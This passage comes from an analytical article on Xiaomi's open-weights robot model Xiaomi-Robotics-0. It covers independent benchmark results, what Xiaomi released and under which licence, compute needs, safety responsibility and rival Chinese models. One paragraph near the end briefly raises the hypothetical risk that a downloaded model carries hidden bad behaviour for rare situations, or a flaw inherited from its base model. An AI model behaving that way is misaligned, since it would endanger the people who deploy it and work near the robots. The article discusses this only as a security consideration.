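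That loss fits poorly with Xiaomi's results on SimplerEnv, where changing the appearance of the scenes lowered the score only from 85.5% to 74.7%. The company interprets those results as evidence of robust visual generalisation. The training data probably explain the difference. For SimplerEnv, the model learned from a large collection of real recordings with natural variety. For RoboDojo, it learned from 100 demonstrations per task in unchanging scenes, plus 100 recordings of simple movements in varied ones. The model can apparently tolerate the kinds of change its training data contain, but its pre-training does not provide that tolerance when the new data lack those changes.

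### From simulation to real arms

Chen and colleagues tested ten of the models on real robots, using three different pairs of arms. Each pair had six tasks, and each model attempted every task ten times, for a total of 180 attempts per model. Three evaluators scored the videos without knowing which model they were watching. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 came fourth with 7.9 points and succeeded in seven attempts, or 3.9%. π0.5 came first with 22.9 points and 23 successes, or 12.8%. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap. The models just above and below Xiaomi's had eight and six successes, so they performed about as well as it did. Human operators completed every task.

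Five of Xiaomi's seven successes came with one pair of arms, the ARX X5: two in covering blocks, two in storing an object in a safe, and one in inserting tubes. The other two came from stacking bowls with a second pair. The model never completed a task with the third pair, the Piper X.

One of the Piper X tasks was taking apart Lego. Xiaomi's model failed all ten attempts and averaged 0.7 points out of 100 for partial progress. π0.5 succeeded once and earned 14.8 points. In Xiaomi's laboratory, Xiaomi's model had taken apart structures of up to 20 bricks, with what the company called a high success rate.

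Xiaomi had 338 hours of Lego demonstrations on its own robot, while Chen and colleagues recorded roughly one hour for each task, in 100 demonstrations averaging about 36 seconds. Xiaomi included its Lego recordings in pre-training, so the published model had already learned the skill on one robot. An hour of demonstrations evidently was not enough to transfer it to another. This matters to anyone who hopes to download the model and avoid most of the data collection, though π0.5 also needed far more than an hour, judging by its single success.

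An outside team may also get worse results from a model than its developers can. Chen and colleagues had to train 30 models with different code and different requirements, and on the real robots they trained each model only once per pair of arms. Xiaomi could adjust its settings until its model did well on the company's own two tasks. Some of the gap between 3.9% and Xiaomi's results may therefore be due to unsuitable training settings rather than the model. Unstable measurement is a less likely reason, at least in simulation. When the team repeated part of the test on three graphics cards, the average success rate of Xiaomi's model varied by only about half a percentage point.

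RoboDojo also provides the clearest evidence that, among models that have nearly solved LIBERO, a higher LIBERO score does not predict which one will learn harder tasks. OpenVLA-OFT scores 97.1% on LIBERO but finished last in RoboDojo's simulation, with a success rate of 0.02%. MolmoAct2 scores 97.2% on LIBERO and succeeded in 0.38% of RoboDojo trials. π0.5 scores slightly lower on LIBERO, at 96.9%, but succeeded in 6.91% of RoboDojo trials.

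### Where do the leading scores stand?

InternVLA-A1.5, a model from July 2026, scored 98.9% on LIBERO, 0.2 points above Xiaomi's model, according to figures that Qian and colleagues list. That difference amounts to about four trials in 2,000, so it is no more meaningful than Xiaomi's lead over EO-1.

The CALVIN record lasted longer. Wizwand, a website that automatically compiles published scores, still had Xiaomi's 4.75 at the top of its ABC→D list when the list included entries from March 2026, the best of which reached 4.51. On the WidowX part of SimplerEnv, Wizwand lists a March entry that matches Xiaomi's 79.2%, with a better score on the eggplant task and a worse one on the spoon task.

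Xiaomi's next model has overtaken the model that led RoboDojo in July. It scored 20.07 points in simulation, almost three times as many as Xiaomi-Robotics-0.

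## What exactly did Xiaomi open, and who can use it?

Outside teams could test Xiaomi-Robotics-0 because Xiaomi had published its weights. Anyone could run the model from February 2026, but Xiaomi did not publish the code for training it on a new task until 27 April.

| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained weights | released in February |
| Weights adapted to the simulations, in five versions | released in February |
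| Code for running the model (inference code) | released in February |
| Code for preparing data and post-training the model | released on 27 April |
| Weights adapted to the Lego, towel and earbud tasks | not on Xiaomi's Hugging Face page at the start of May |
| Xiaomi's own robot recordings | not on that page at the start of May |
| Code for pre-training | not part of either release |

In its technical report, Xiaomi promises "pre-trained and post-trained checkpoints" (saved sets of weights). The post-trained checkpoints on its Hugging Face page were two for CALVIN, two for SimplerEnv and one for LIBERO. The versions that took apart Lego and folded towels were missing, so a laboratory with the same arms and cameras could not download the towel-folding model and check the reported rate of 1.2 towels per minute.

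The April release matters most for asynchronous execution, the model's distinguishing feature. Until then, other developers had to rebuild Xiaomi's training method from a description that omits the error-weighting formula and the width of the attention mask. A complete training pipeline has to contain both, and it also lets others test Xiaomi's remedies one at a time.

### What the licence permits

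The weights are under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to *Xiaomi-Robotics-0-Pretrain*, a catalogue page from Mixpeek, which runs AI models for search systems. Mixpeek's page for the LIBERO version, *Xiaomi-Robotics-0-LIBERO*, lists the same licence.

Apache 2.0 allows anyone to use, change and redistribute the material, including in products for sale, without paying Xiaomi or asking permission. People who pass it on must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. They do not have to publish their improvements, so a company could adapt the model to its own robot, keep the new weights secret and sell the result. The licence does not let it use Xiaomi's trademarks to sell it.

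Unlike the MIT licence of Xiaomi's MiMo models, Apache 2.0 includes an explicit patent licence. It covers any Xiaomi patents that a user would necessarily infringe by using the company's contributions, and it ends if the user sues anyone for patent infringement over the same material. It cannot cover other owners' patents, which could matter to a manufacturer because Xiaomi adopted methods from other groups, including Physical Intelligence's training method for continuous movement.

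A licence on weights does not automatically cover code or recordings. A company that plans to sell a product should also check the licence file in the code repository and the terms of any public recordings it adds.

### What stayed closed

At the start of May, Xiaomi's Hugging Face page listed no public data sets, so the recordings for the Lego, towel and earbud tasks were not available there. The Lego and towel recordings may make up as much as 40% of the robot data used in pre-training.

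Xiaomi partly discloses the rest of the data. The technical report charts the data's composition, cites several public collections of images and text, and names DROID and MolmoAct as examples of the public robot collections. It does not explain how Xiaomi selected or filtered the robot recordings.

Without the pre-training code, the first of the two pre-training steps is harder to reproduce than the second. The post-training code should contain much of what the second step needs, because Xiaomi uses the same flow-matching loss when it adapts the model to a robot that pauses between action chunks. In the first step, the VLM proposes several action chunks and trains on images and text at the same time, and Xiaomi does not state the number of proposals in its technical report.

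Even with all the code and data, few laboratories could repeat the pre-training, which processed about 1.3 billion examples in its main run. The missing material matters more to researchers who want to know why the model works, because they cannot remove the Lego and towel recordings and retrain the model to measure how much of its skill came from them.

### Open source or open weights?

The title of the technical report calls the model "open-sourced". The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI, and the model doesn't meet it. Under this definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. To make that possible in practice, the developer has to provide three things:

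- the parameters, on terms that guarantee those freedoms
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

Xiaomi meets the first requirement for the versions it released under Apache 2.0. It only partly meets the second, because it has not released the pre-training code. It falls furthest short of the third, which calls for a list of every public data source and a complete description of all training data, including how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and filtered it.

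The definition does not require developers to publish all their data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the organization wants open-source AI to exist in fields such as medicine, where developers often cannot legally share records. Developers may withhold such data if they describe it in detail, but according to the same page, they should provide all the training data they can legally share. Recordings of robot arms handling bricks and towels seem unlikely to raise the privacy problems that medical records do. Xiaomi gives no reason for withholding the recordings, but their commercial value is a plausible one, since they took hundreds of hours of paid work to make.

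In *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), the think tank Open Future welcomed the definition for making clear what is not open-source AI, but called its rules on data sharing contentious. Some critics want developers to publish all training data. The Open Source Initiative replies that this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Xiaomi's release meets neither the critics' standard nor the definition's, because the company does not publish all the training data or describe them fully.

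The most accurate label is "open weights, with open code for post-training". "Open-source weights" would be inaccurate, because the definition applies the same three requirements to weights that a developer calls open source. When the initiative's volunteers tested language models against the definition, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed, while OLMo, from the American research institute AI2, passed. The initiative does not certify individual models, so there is no official ruling on Xiaomi's.

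The label makes little difference to an engineer who wants a robot to sort parts. The engineer needs the weights, the training code and the right to sell the result.

### What does it take to run and train the model?

Someone without a robot can download the LIBERO version and try it in simulation on a single RTX 4090. The model's 4.7 billion parameters need about 9.4 GB of memory at 16-bit precision, and the card has 24 GB, which leaves room for the camera images and the KV cache.

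Training needs much more memory. In a common set-up, each parameter needs two bytes for itself, two for its gradient (the direction in which training should change it) and 12 for the optimiser, the program that makes the changes. That comes to 16 bytes, or about 75 GB for the whole model. Xiaomi used a technique called ZeRO-2, which gives every graphics card a full copy of the parameters but divides the other 14 bytes among the cards. The memory per card is then

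M = 2P + 14P/n

where P is the number of parameters and n the number of cards. With eight cards, M is about 17.6 GB. Eight RTX 4090s could just hold this, with some 6 GB left on each for the intermediate results of the calculation, which also take up memory. Two data-centre cards with 80 GB each would need about 42 GB apiece and have more room to spare. Methods that train only a small part of a model need far less, but Xiaomi reports no results for them.

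Post-training also takes time. Xiaomi used 2,048 examples per step, for 40,000 steps on Lego and 80,000 on towels, or about 82 million and 164 million examples. It does not state how many cards it used or how long the training took. If one card could process 20 examples per second, a figure chosen here for illustration, the Lego training would take 47 days and the towel training 95. Eight cards at the same rate would need about 6 and 12 days. A small laboratory could rent an eight-card machine, but it could not do the training overnight on the computer that runs its robot. It would also have to record demonstrations on its own robot, even for folding towels.

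### Packing earbuds after 20 hours of demonstrations

Xiaomi released the training code together with the earbud demonstration, for which it used 20 hours of recordings. The task is difficult for two reasons, according to the website BestHub's summary of Xiaomi's article on the release. The gap between an earbud and its slot is less than a millimetre, so a small error in position makes the insertion fail. The case is also so smooth that the earbud slides when it touches the surface, so the robot has to correct its movement quickly. The task is therefore a good test of Xiaomi's remedies, since a model that just continued its previous movement would push the earbud past the slot.

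Twenty hours is a twentieth of the 400 hours Xiaomi recorded for towel folding. An operator recording four hours a day would need five working days to collect 20 hours and 100 working days to collect 400.

But three sets in a row are too few to show that the skill is reliable, and Xiaomi's project page gives no success rate. Xiaomi also does not say how many runs it made before the successful one. It does not compare the result with that of another model trained on the same 20 hours, so it is unclear how much the pre-trained weights helped.

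In RoboDojo, about one hour of demonstrations per task was far too little to adapt the model to other robots. The model may become useful on a new robot with somewhere between one and 20 hours, or it may need more. Training it on the same task with 1, 5, 10 and 20 hours of demonstrations and counting the successes would settle this, but nobody has published that experiment.

### Who has used it?

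At the start of May, Hugging Face showed 1,403 downloads for the six versions. The site normally counts the previous 30 days, so this figure excludes the weeks just after the launch. The five simulation versions had 735 downloads, more than half the total, including 547 for the LIBERO version. The pre-trained version had the other 668. Someone with a real robot would normally start from the pre-trained version, so many of these downloads probably came from people who wanted to check or compare benchmark scores.

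In its April article, Xiaomi claimed that the model had reached sixth place worldwide in Hugging Face downloads among VLA models. The summary gives no date or number for this ranking. The claim is compatible with the modest download count, because few people own a robot that can use such a model. Downloads are also a poor measure of users, since one program can add to the count each time it fetches the same file, and ten people in a laboratory can share a single download.

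Research provides better evidence of use. In the studies discussed earlier, Chen, Qian, Kachaev and their colleagues all ran the model and found weaknesses that Xiaomi's own tests had not shown. But all three teams were testing the model rather than building a new robot system on it.

Commercial use is harder to establish. In *NWO Robotics API*, a post on a forum for robot developers, Ciprian Pater advertises a cloud service that sends commands for handling objects to Xiaomi-Robotics-0. Pater says the service adds task planning, coordination of several robots and safety monitoring, but names no customers and gives no test data in the post. Pater also claims a response time below 50 ms from anywhere in the world. Xiaomi's model needs 80 ms just to compute a chunk on an RTX 4090, so either the service would have to use much faster computation or the figure covers only the network's reply.

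Mixpeek also offers to run the pre-trained version for its customers. Its page describes sending the model's outputs to a searchable database, which is an unusual use for robot arm commands, and the text reads like a standard description used for every model in the catalogue. Neither offer shows that any business uses the model in its operations.

Newcomers can also use Xiaomi-Robotics-1, the successor to Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which Xiaomi opened on 5 August. TechNode reported that this release also covers post-training and deployment.

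### Who is responsible for safe operation?

Xiaomi's technical report contains no safety evaluation. The company measured bricks sorted and towels folded, but not how hard the arms push, what happens when a hand enters the workspace, or whether the robot would follow an instruction that endangers someone. Its project page has no guidance on these either.

Pater writes that the interface for running the base model lacks collision detection and an emergency stop. He has an interest in saying so, because he sells a product that is supposed to supply both, but the criticism fits Xiaomi's description of the model, which returns a list of movements for other equipment to carry out. He also claims an emergency stop within 10 ms, but that stop would have to work on the robot itself, because a command sent through a cloud service with a response time of up to 50 ms could not reliably arrive that fast.

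The model is too slow to serve as a safety device. In the earlier example of asynchronous execution, up to 433 ms can pass between an event and the first movement that takes it into account. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels about 22 cm in that time. This assumes that the model recognises the danger and responds correctly, which Xiaomi did not test. Whoever deploys the model therefore needs an independent stop button and limits on speed and force that the model cannot override. If people work nearby, the robot also needs a barrier or sensors that halt it when someone comes close.

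The controller also needs a rule for when a computation finishes late. Xiaomi's method assumes that the next chunk is ready before the committed movements run out. It may not be if another program slows down the graphics card, and the technical report does not specify what the robot should do then. Slowing to a halt would often be sensible, but a robot holding something heavy may first have to put it down.

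Lego bricks shot out of the workspace in Xiaomi's tests, which suggests a physical hazard, though the company treats this only as a loss of accuracy. An operator working with glass or metal parts would need a screen or eye protection.

Loading the model also raises a security question. Mixpeek's catalogue lists the weights in the "safetensors" format, which stores numbers and cannot run a program by itself. But the catalogue also lists the tag "custom_code", which on Hugging Face means that loading the model involves Python code supplied by its developer. A company should read that code and lock the version it uses, so that later changes to the files don't reach a working robot unnoticed.

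Under Apache 2.0, Xiaomi supplies the material "as is", without any warranty, and excludes its liability for damage as far as the law allows. An open release is not necessarily a safe one, because the Open Source Initiative deliberately leaves safety out of its definition. A company that adapts the model changes its weights and usually the robot it runs on, so even thorough testing by Xiaomi would not have covered the finished machine. The company itself has to test that machine with the objects and people that will be around it.

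## Where does the release stand among China's open robot models?

In January and February 2026, at least six Chinese groups, including Xiaomi, presented AI models for robots. Several of the others had far more robot data than Xiaomi.

The run of releases had begun the previous summer, when *EO-1* (Qu, Song and colleagues, 2025) presented the model that later came closest to Xiaomi's on LIBERO. X Square Robot, a start-up, followed in September with WALL-OSS, described in *Igniting VLMs toward the Embodied Space* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In January 2026, Ant Group's robotics company Robbyant published LingBot-VLA, described in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Spirit AI released Spirit-v1.5 the same month. Its announcement was titled "Clean data is the enemy of great robot foundation models", according to the references in *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026).

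Other models released in February include RDT2 from Tsinghua University, DM0 from the start-up Dexmal and the AI developer StepFun, and RynnBrain from Alibaba's DAMO research institute, which Alibaba open-sourced on 10 February, two days before Xiaomi's release. The robot manufacturers AgiBot and Unitree also published models, GO-1 and UnifoLM-VLA-0 respectively.

The table lists seven of these releases, including a later version of LingBot-VLA. All the Qwen models in it come from Alibaba.

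| Date | Model and maker | Built from | Training data | What the maker opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | EO-1, EO-Robotics project | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 1.2 million robot recordings, mostly from public collections | weights, training code, the project's own data set |
| Sept 2025 | WALL-OSS, X Square Robot | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | over 10,000 hours, including questions about images | weights, training code |
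| Jan 2026 | LingBot-VLA, Robbyant | Qwen2.5-VL | about 20,000 hours from robots | weights, code, benchmark data |
| Feb 2026 | RDT2, Tsinghua University | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | over 10,000 hours from hand-held grippers | the gripper data set |
| Feb 2026 | DM0, Dexmal and StepFun | Qwen3-1.7B, a language model | web, driving and robot data | weights, code |
| Feb 2026 | Xiaomi-Robotics-0, Xiaomi | Qwen3-VL-4B | 200 million timesteps, roughly 1,850 hours | weights, code for running it; post-training code in April |
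| July 2026 | LingBot-VLA 2.0, Robbyant | second version of LingBot-VLA | 50,000 hours from robots, 10,000 hours of human video | weights, code |

New models kept appearing after February. In May, *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presented a new version of WALL-OSS. Dexmal followed DM0 with OpenDM, also called DM0.5, which *CogWAM* (2026) lists with a public code repository. In their July survey of recent work for RoboDojo, Chen and colleagues also named JoyAI-RA, LDA-1B, Motus, Qwen-RobotManip, LingBot-VA and G0.5, a model from the robot maker Galaxea.

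### More robots: LingBot-VLA

Robbyant aimed to record as much data as possible on real robots. Its operators controlled nine kinds of two-armed robot, including AgiBot's G1, two Galaxea models and a walking humanoid from Leju. They collected 20,000 hours of data, about 11 times the estimated total for Xiaomi-Robotics-0. People then cut the videos into single actions, and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters wrote an instruction for each clip.

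Robbyant also measured what the extra data contributed, which Xiaomi did not do in February. Wu and colleagues trained versions of the model on 3,000 to 20,000 hours of data and tested each on new tasks. Success rates rose across the whole range without levelling off. This is evidence that Xiaomi's model, trained on less than a tenth as much data, could have improved with more data alone.

For the main comparison, Robbyant used GM-100, a set of 100 tasks, on four types of robot. It trained every model on 130 demonstrations per task and tested it on the same robot used to record them. LingBot-VLA succeeded in 16.9% of trials on average, π0.5 in 13.0%, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 in 7.3% and WALL-OSS in 3.9%. The order is unlikely to be due to chance, since the comparison included 22,500 trials, but Robbyant was testing its own model.

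In the same experiment, the best version of LingBot-VLA learned to estimate depth (the distance of objects from the camera) with the help of a second Robbyant model. This added complexity raised the average only from 16.2% to 16.9%, and the version without depth did better on two of the four robots.

### No robots: RDT2

In *RDT2*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided the cost of robots by recording people with the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), a hand-held gripper with a camera and a tracker. When a person squeezes the gripper to pick up a cup, for example, the device records the camera's view, the hand's movement and how far the gripper opens. The team built about 100 of these devices with stiffer materials than the original design, replaced camera-based tracking with infrared, and sent them to more than 100 homes.

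UMI data also reduce the problem of differing embodiments. If a robot arm carries the same gripper and the same model of camera used to collect the training data, its images look much like the training images, whatever the arm itself looks like. RDT2 could therefore control arms it had never trained on, provided a laboratory first fitted them with the right gripper and camera. This is an advance over Xiaomi's February model, which needs demonstrations from each new robot.

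RDT2 trains in three stages, and the first two resemble Xiaomi's. In the first, the VLM learns to predict movements. Xiaomi had its VLM propose several action chunks, while the Tsinghua team converted each chunk into tokens by residual vector quantisation, which approximates a value in rounds. To encode 0.83, for example, the first round might choose from 0, 0.5 and 1. The closest is 1, which leaves an error of −0.17. The second round might choose from −0.2, 0 and 0.2. The closest to the error is −0.2, so the two choices together stand for 0.8. RDT2 does this with long lists of numbers that summarise a whole chunk, so a few tokens can describe many movements. The VLM learns to predict these tokens as it would words, which Liu and colleagues argue preserves its existing knowledge.

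In the second stage, the team freezes the VLM and trains a separate network of 400 million parameters by flow matching. Like Xiaomi's DiT, this network turns noise into movement in five steps. A third stage, for very fast tasks such as table tennis, trains it to do this in one step. Xiaomi keeps all five steps and lets the robot move while they run. The two approaches are compatible, since a one-step network would shorten the time that Xiaomi's action prefix has to cover.

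### Robot data from the start: DM0

Most VLA models begin with a finished VLM and add robot data later. *DM0* (2026) argues that this is too late, because images and text from the web contain little about how objects move and respond to force. Dexmal and StepFun instead attached an image encoder to a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and trained the combination on a 1.2-trillion-token mix of web pages, textbooks, driving scenes and robot images. They then added a network that generates movements by flow matching.

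DM0 also handles forgetting differently. Like Xiaomi, its developers keep the movement generator's errors from altering the VLM, but they continue training the VLM on images and text and on predicting movements as tokens, rather than freezing it. Before DM0 moves a robot, it can write out the next subtask, mark the target object with a box, sketch the gripper's path across the image and predict a rough version of the movement. Each step narrows down the next one. DM0 can also skip these steps and generate the movement directly, which should be faster.

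Dexmal tested DM0 on 30 tasks in *RoboChallenge* (2025), an online system for comparing models on real robots. With a separate version trained for each task, DM0 succeeded in 62.0% of trials, more than ten percentage points above the previous leader, GigaBrain-0.1. A single version for all tasks succeeded in 37.3%. The gap shows how much these models still depend on training for one task at a time. Xiaomi also trained its model separately for its Lego and towel tests.

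### Does RynnBrain move a robot?

RynnBrain's base models are VLMs that locate objects, reason about a scene and plan, but don't output movements, so their closest Xiaomi counterpart is MiMo-Embodied. Alibaba also trained four specialised variants from them, one of which, RynnBrain-VLA, produces robot actions. According to *RynnBrain* (2026), Alibaba released the whole family under Apache 2.0, the same licence as Xiaomi's weights.

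*RynnBrain 1.1* (2026), a later version, reports that RynnBrain-VLA did substantially better on tasks with many steps than a VLA model built on Qwen when both received the same post-training. A robot may therefore benefit from a VLM already trained on objects and spaces. Xiaomi built on an ordinary Qwen model rather than on MiMo-Embodied, and it has published no such comparison for its own models.

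Alibaba's Qwen team, whose models most of its competitors use, presented its own robot model in May. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) combines Qwen3.5-4B with a movement generator of 1.15 billion parameters. The generator first learns to produce movements from text alone. The team argues that a short instruction such as "pick up the red cup" has to expand into hundreds of joint positions, and that the generator can learn much of this expansion without images. Each instruction begins with a description of the robot, such as how many arms it has and how many commands it takes per second, so one network can control different robots. The model can steer a robot through a building as well as move its arms.

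Alibaba's Qwen-VLA scored 97.9% on LIBERO and 73.7% on SimplerEnv's WidowX tasks, compared with 98.7% and 79.2% for Xiaomi's model. Both gaps could be due to chance. Alibaba's result is arguably stronger because Alibaba used one model for all the benchmarks, while Xiaomi trained a separate version for each.

### What was distinctive about Xiaomi's model?

Xiaomi recorded only 738 hours of its own robot data, all on tasks with Lego and towels, while Tsinghua collected over 10,000 hours and Robbyant about 20,000. Xiaomi supplemented its recordings with public datasets, which the EO-1 team had relied on even more. This was enough to do well on LIBERO and CALVIN, but apparently not on RoboDojo. Xiaomi evidently didn't consider a small dataset an advantage, since its next model, five months later, used 100,000 hours of UMI recordings.

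Xiaomi's emphasis on smooth movement was more unusual. Wu and colleagues stress breadth and cheap training, Liu and colleagues stress unfamiliar robots, and *DM0* stresses physical understanding. Xiaomi's main technical contribution in February was a way to keep the arms moving during computation without making the model ignore its camera input. Tsinghua also worked on speed with a one-step version of RDT2, but as an addition for special tasks.

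Xiaomi also differs from most of its rivals as a company. It owns a car factory that it has a reason to automate, whereas a start-up has to find a factory willing to try its model. Xiaomi's appliances are already in many homes, which could later help it reach household customers. However, the published model's training data include no recordings from Xiaomi's factories or appliances, so these advantages did not contribute to its benchmark scores and do not benefit other companies that download the weights.

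### Why do so many companies open their models?

Developers usually explain their releases in general terms. Zhai and colleagues write that there were too few general models for robots and that they wanted to support reproducible research. *RynnBrain* mentions helping the community. These reasons may be sincere, but they don't explain why a company would give away something that took thousands of hours of paid work. Five further reasons are plausible, though the evidence for them varies.

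Xiaomi is the clearest case of a developer using an open model to recruit, since Lei Jun invited people to join the robotics team in the same post that announced the model. Engineers can inspect an open model before applying, and the company can see who improves it. The other developers probably share this motive, but it is undocumented.

Robbyant comes close to saying that it wants to set standards. It published the GM-100 recordings along with its model, LingBot-VLA, and says it wants to promote "sound evaluation standards". If other laboratories adopt the GM-100 benchmark, they will compare their models with LingBot-VLA on tasks Robbyant has already prepared for.

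Robbyant's training code may spread its methods more widely than its model does. On eight graphics cards, the code processes 261 examples per second, 1.5 to 2.8 times as many as earlier software for such models. At that rate, Xiaomi's model would get through the 82 million examples of its Lego training in less than four days. A laboratory that saves a week of computing on every experiment has good reason to keep using the code.

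AgiBot, Galaxea and Unitree earn money from hardware, and good free software makes their robots more valuable. Public recordings for training models do the same. Qu and colleagues trained EO-1 partly on AgiBot's public data, and Dexmal used public data from both AgiBot and Galaxea. Since a model tends to work best on robots like those in its training data, each reuse makes AgiBot's and Galaxea's machines a slightly safer purchase. This is an inference from how the models work. The same incentive cannot explain Xiaomi's release, because Xiaomi had no robot arm to sell.

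Galaxea also benefits more directly from its release, by collecting contact details from potential customers and job applicants. Anyone who wants the G0.5 files for RoboDojo has to share their details first, according to OpenGalaxea's *G05 RoboDojo Checkpoints and Training Assets*. The page also restricts access to the version for real robots until its evaluation is complete, so the release has so far been less open than Xiaomi's.

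All six models in the table from August 2025 to February 2026 are built on a Qwen model and generate movements by flow matching. Alibaba's free Qwen models made it possible for a small team to enter the field. They also make secrecy less valuable, since a competitor can download the same vision-language model and read about the same training methods. This explains why companies gave up little by opening their work. It does not explain why they chose to do so, since building on an open model does not oblige a company to release its own.

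Their choices about what to release fit this explanation. They usually release weights and code, which a competitor could approximate anyway. Robbyant released its benchmark data, but the release it describes does not include its 20,000 hours of pre-training recordings. X Square Robot's announced release consists of code and weights. The main exception is the Tsinghua team, which describes its 10,000 hours of UMI data as open source. A university has less to lose than a company from releasing such data.

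China's government wants robot technology to spread. The guidelines for the development plan that runs to 2030 name humanoid robots as one of six new drivers of growth. In November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, promised to promote technology sharing in the industry to bring robots into practical use sooner, as Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025) reported. An open release suits that policy and may earn a company goodwill.

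But there is no sign that officials asked for these releases. EO-1 and WALL-OSS appeared before the commission's statement, and no developer cited policy as a reason for its release. The commission spoke of sharing technology and industrial resources in general, without singling out model weights.

### How do they compare with open models from elsewhere?

Developers outside China also release open robot models. Physical Intelligence distributes its π models through a code repository called openpi, and Xiaomi, Robbyant, Dexmal and the Tsinghua team all used π0.5 as a baseline. Nvidia, which sells the chips that most of these models run on, publishes the GR00T series for humanoids and other robots. MolmoAct2, developed partly by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, came with recordings from two kinds of low-cost robot arm. Other researchers now train models on those recordings.

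*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these three with two Chinese models in September and October 2026. It did not include Xiaomi's models. The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations for each of 20 tasks, trained every model on them using its developer's recommended procedure, and ran 25 trials per task. The robots were the SO-101, a cheap single arm; the Franka, a research arm; a pair of YAM arms; and Unitree's G1 humanoid. The table shows average success rates over the five tasks for each robot.

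| Model | Developer | SO-101 | Franka | Two YAM arms | G1 humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Physical Intelligence | 77.6% | 84.0% | 93.6% | 0% |
| MolmoAct2 | Allen Institute for AI and partners | 59.2% | 54.4% | 49.6% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Nvidia | 82.4% | 42.4% | 20.0% | 0% |
| G0.5 | Galaxea | 40.0% | 16.0% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | Robbyant | 36.8% | 40.8% | 30.4% | 0% |

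The two Chinese models have the lowest average scores across the three kinds of arm, with 44% for G0.5 and 36% for LingBot-VLA 2.0, compared with 85% for π0.5. Robbyant had reported that the first version of LingBot-VLA beat π0.5. Xiaomi had also reported that its model beat π0.5, but it scored lower than π0.5 in RoboDojo. Both outside teams used different tasks and robots from the companies, so neither result shows that the company's own test was wrong. Still, the two cases are a good reason to wait for an outside test before believing that a new model is better than π0.5.

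*From Foundation to Application* (2026) describes training LingBot-VLA 2.0 on data from 20 robot configurations and expanding its range of movements to suit more than just two-armed robots. Even so, evaluators stopped its drawer task on the YAM arms after one trial for safety reasons, and the remaining 24 trials counted as failures. Without that task, its YAM average would rise to 38%, still the second lowest. GR00T N1.7 lost a task in the same way after nine trials.

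The order also changes from robot to robot. G0.5 was second on the YAM arms and last on the Franka, where it began to lower a laptop's lid in all 25 trials but got it halfway down in only one. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.24 across the four robots. Results on other machines are therefore a poor basis for ranking Xiaomi's model against these five. No model completed a single task on the humanoid. LingBot-VLA 2.0 and GR00T N1.7 got furthest, meeting about 23% of the intermediate requirements.

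### Too many similar models?

The National Development and Reform Commission promised support but also warned about duplication. On 27 November 2025 its spokeswoman Li Chao told reporters that more than 150 Chinese companies were making humanoid robots, many of them very similar, and that this could crowd out real research. Fortune called the warning a rare official expression of concern and pointed to earlier overinvestment in bicycle sharing and semiconductors, which many small companies did not survive. eWeek's *China Warns Humanoid Robot Firms Over Product Duplication* reports that many of the 150 are start-ups or entrants from other industries. Xiaomi is one of the entrants, having come to robots from phones and appliances.

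Li's argument was about machines and applies only partly to models. Ten similar robots need ten production lines, and the unsold ones become scrap, whereas model weights can be copied for almost nothing, so a laboratory can try several similar models and keep the best. Openness can also prevent duplicated work, as when Dexmal used AgiBot's and Galaxea's recordings instead of making its own.

Companies waste effort by not sharing their recordings. Robbyant, X Square Robot and Xiaomi each paid people to record robots, then trained similar networks from related Qwen models. If they pooled their recordings, each could train on more data than any of them collected alone, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that all of their models would improve. Even within Alibaba, two research groups presented separate VLA models in the same year. Some of this variety is useful, because nobody yet knows whether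 UMI grippers, robot fleets or early training on physical data will work best. But when each developer changes the data, the VLM and the training method at once, it is hard to tell which change affected the results.

Crowding also makes developers compete for places in rankings. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes a problem at RoboArena, where volunteers compare pairs of models on real robots. Some teams often did not finish the comparisons assigned to them, which can distort the results. RoboArena now marks models with few trials. Spirit AI's open model was a contender for first place at the time, but it had this mark, so its position was uncertain. The article doesn't accuse Spirit AI of manipulation.

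For users outside China, a downloaded model raises different security questions from a Chinese-made robot. A robot may send camera images to its manufacturer's servers or receive updates from them. A weights file does neither by itself, and its owner can run it on a computer with no internet connection. But the owner cannot easily check whether the model has learned, by accident or by design, to behave badly in rare situations. A flaw in a Qwen model could also pass into every robot model built on it, including those made in other countries. This risk is hypothetical, and testing the finished robot is the best available protection.

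General-purpose AI may be a more immediate threat to all these developers. Nguyen and colleagues also let three general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, control robot arms without any task-specific training, and compared them with the VLA models on tasks that evaluators improvised. In 901 paired trials, the general-purpose models made more progress in 394 and the VLA models in 265, with 242 ties. Claude and GPT-6 Astra were ahead by 11 to 12 percentage points on average, while Grok was 7.5 points behind. All the systems performed poorly, and none succeeded in more than 13% of trials in any category of task. But the general-purpose models reached that level without the thousands of hours of robot recordings that Robbyant, Tsinghua and Xiaomi used to build their models.

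## What has Xiaomi built on the model since?

On 2 March 2026, 18 days after the release of Xiaomi-Robotics-0, Lei Jun announced that Xiaomi's humanoid robots had begun "internships" in the company's car factory. The robots combined the model with other kinds of sensing and with reinforcement learning. In *Xiaomi Humanoid Robots Begin Internships in Car Factories*, Zhang and Xing (2026) quote Lei as saying that a laboratory can accept 10,000 failures for one success, but a factory needs all of 10,000 tasks to succeed.

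### Nuts, boxes and covers in the car factory

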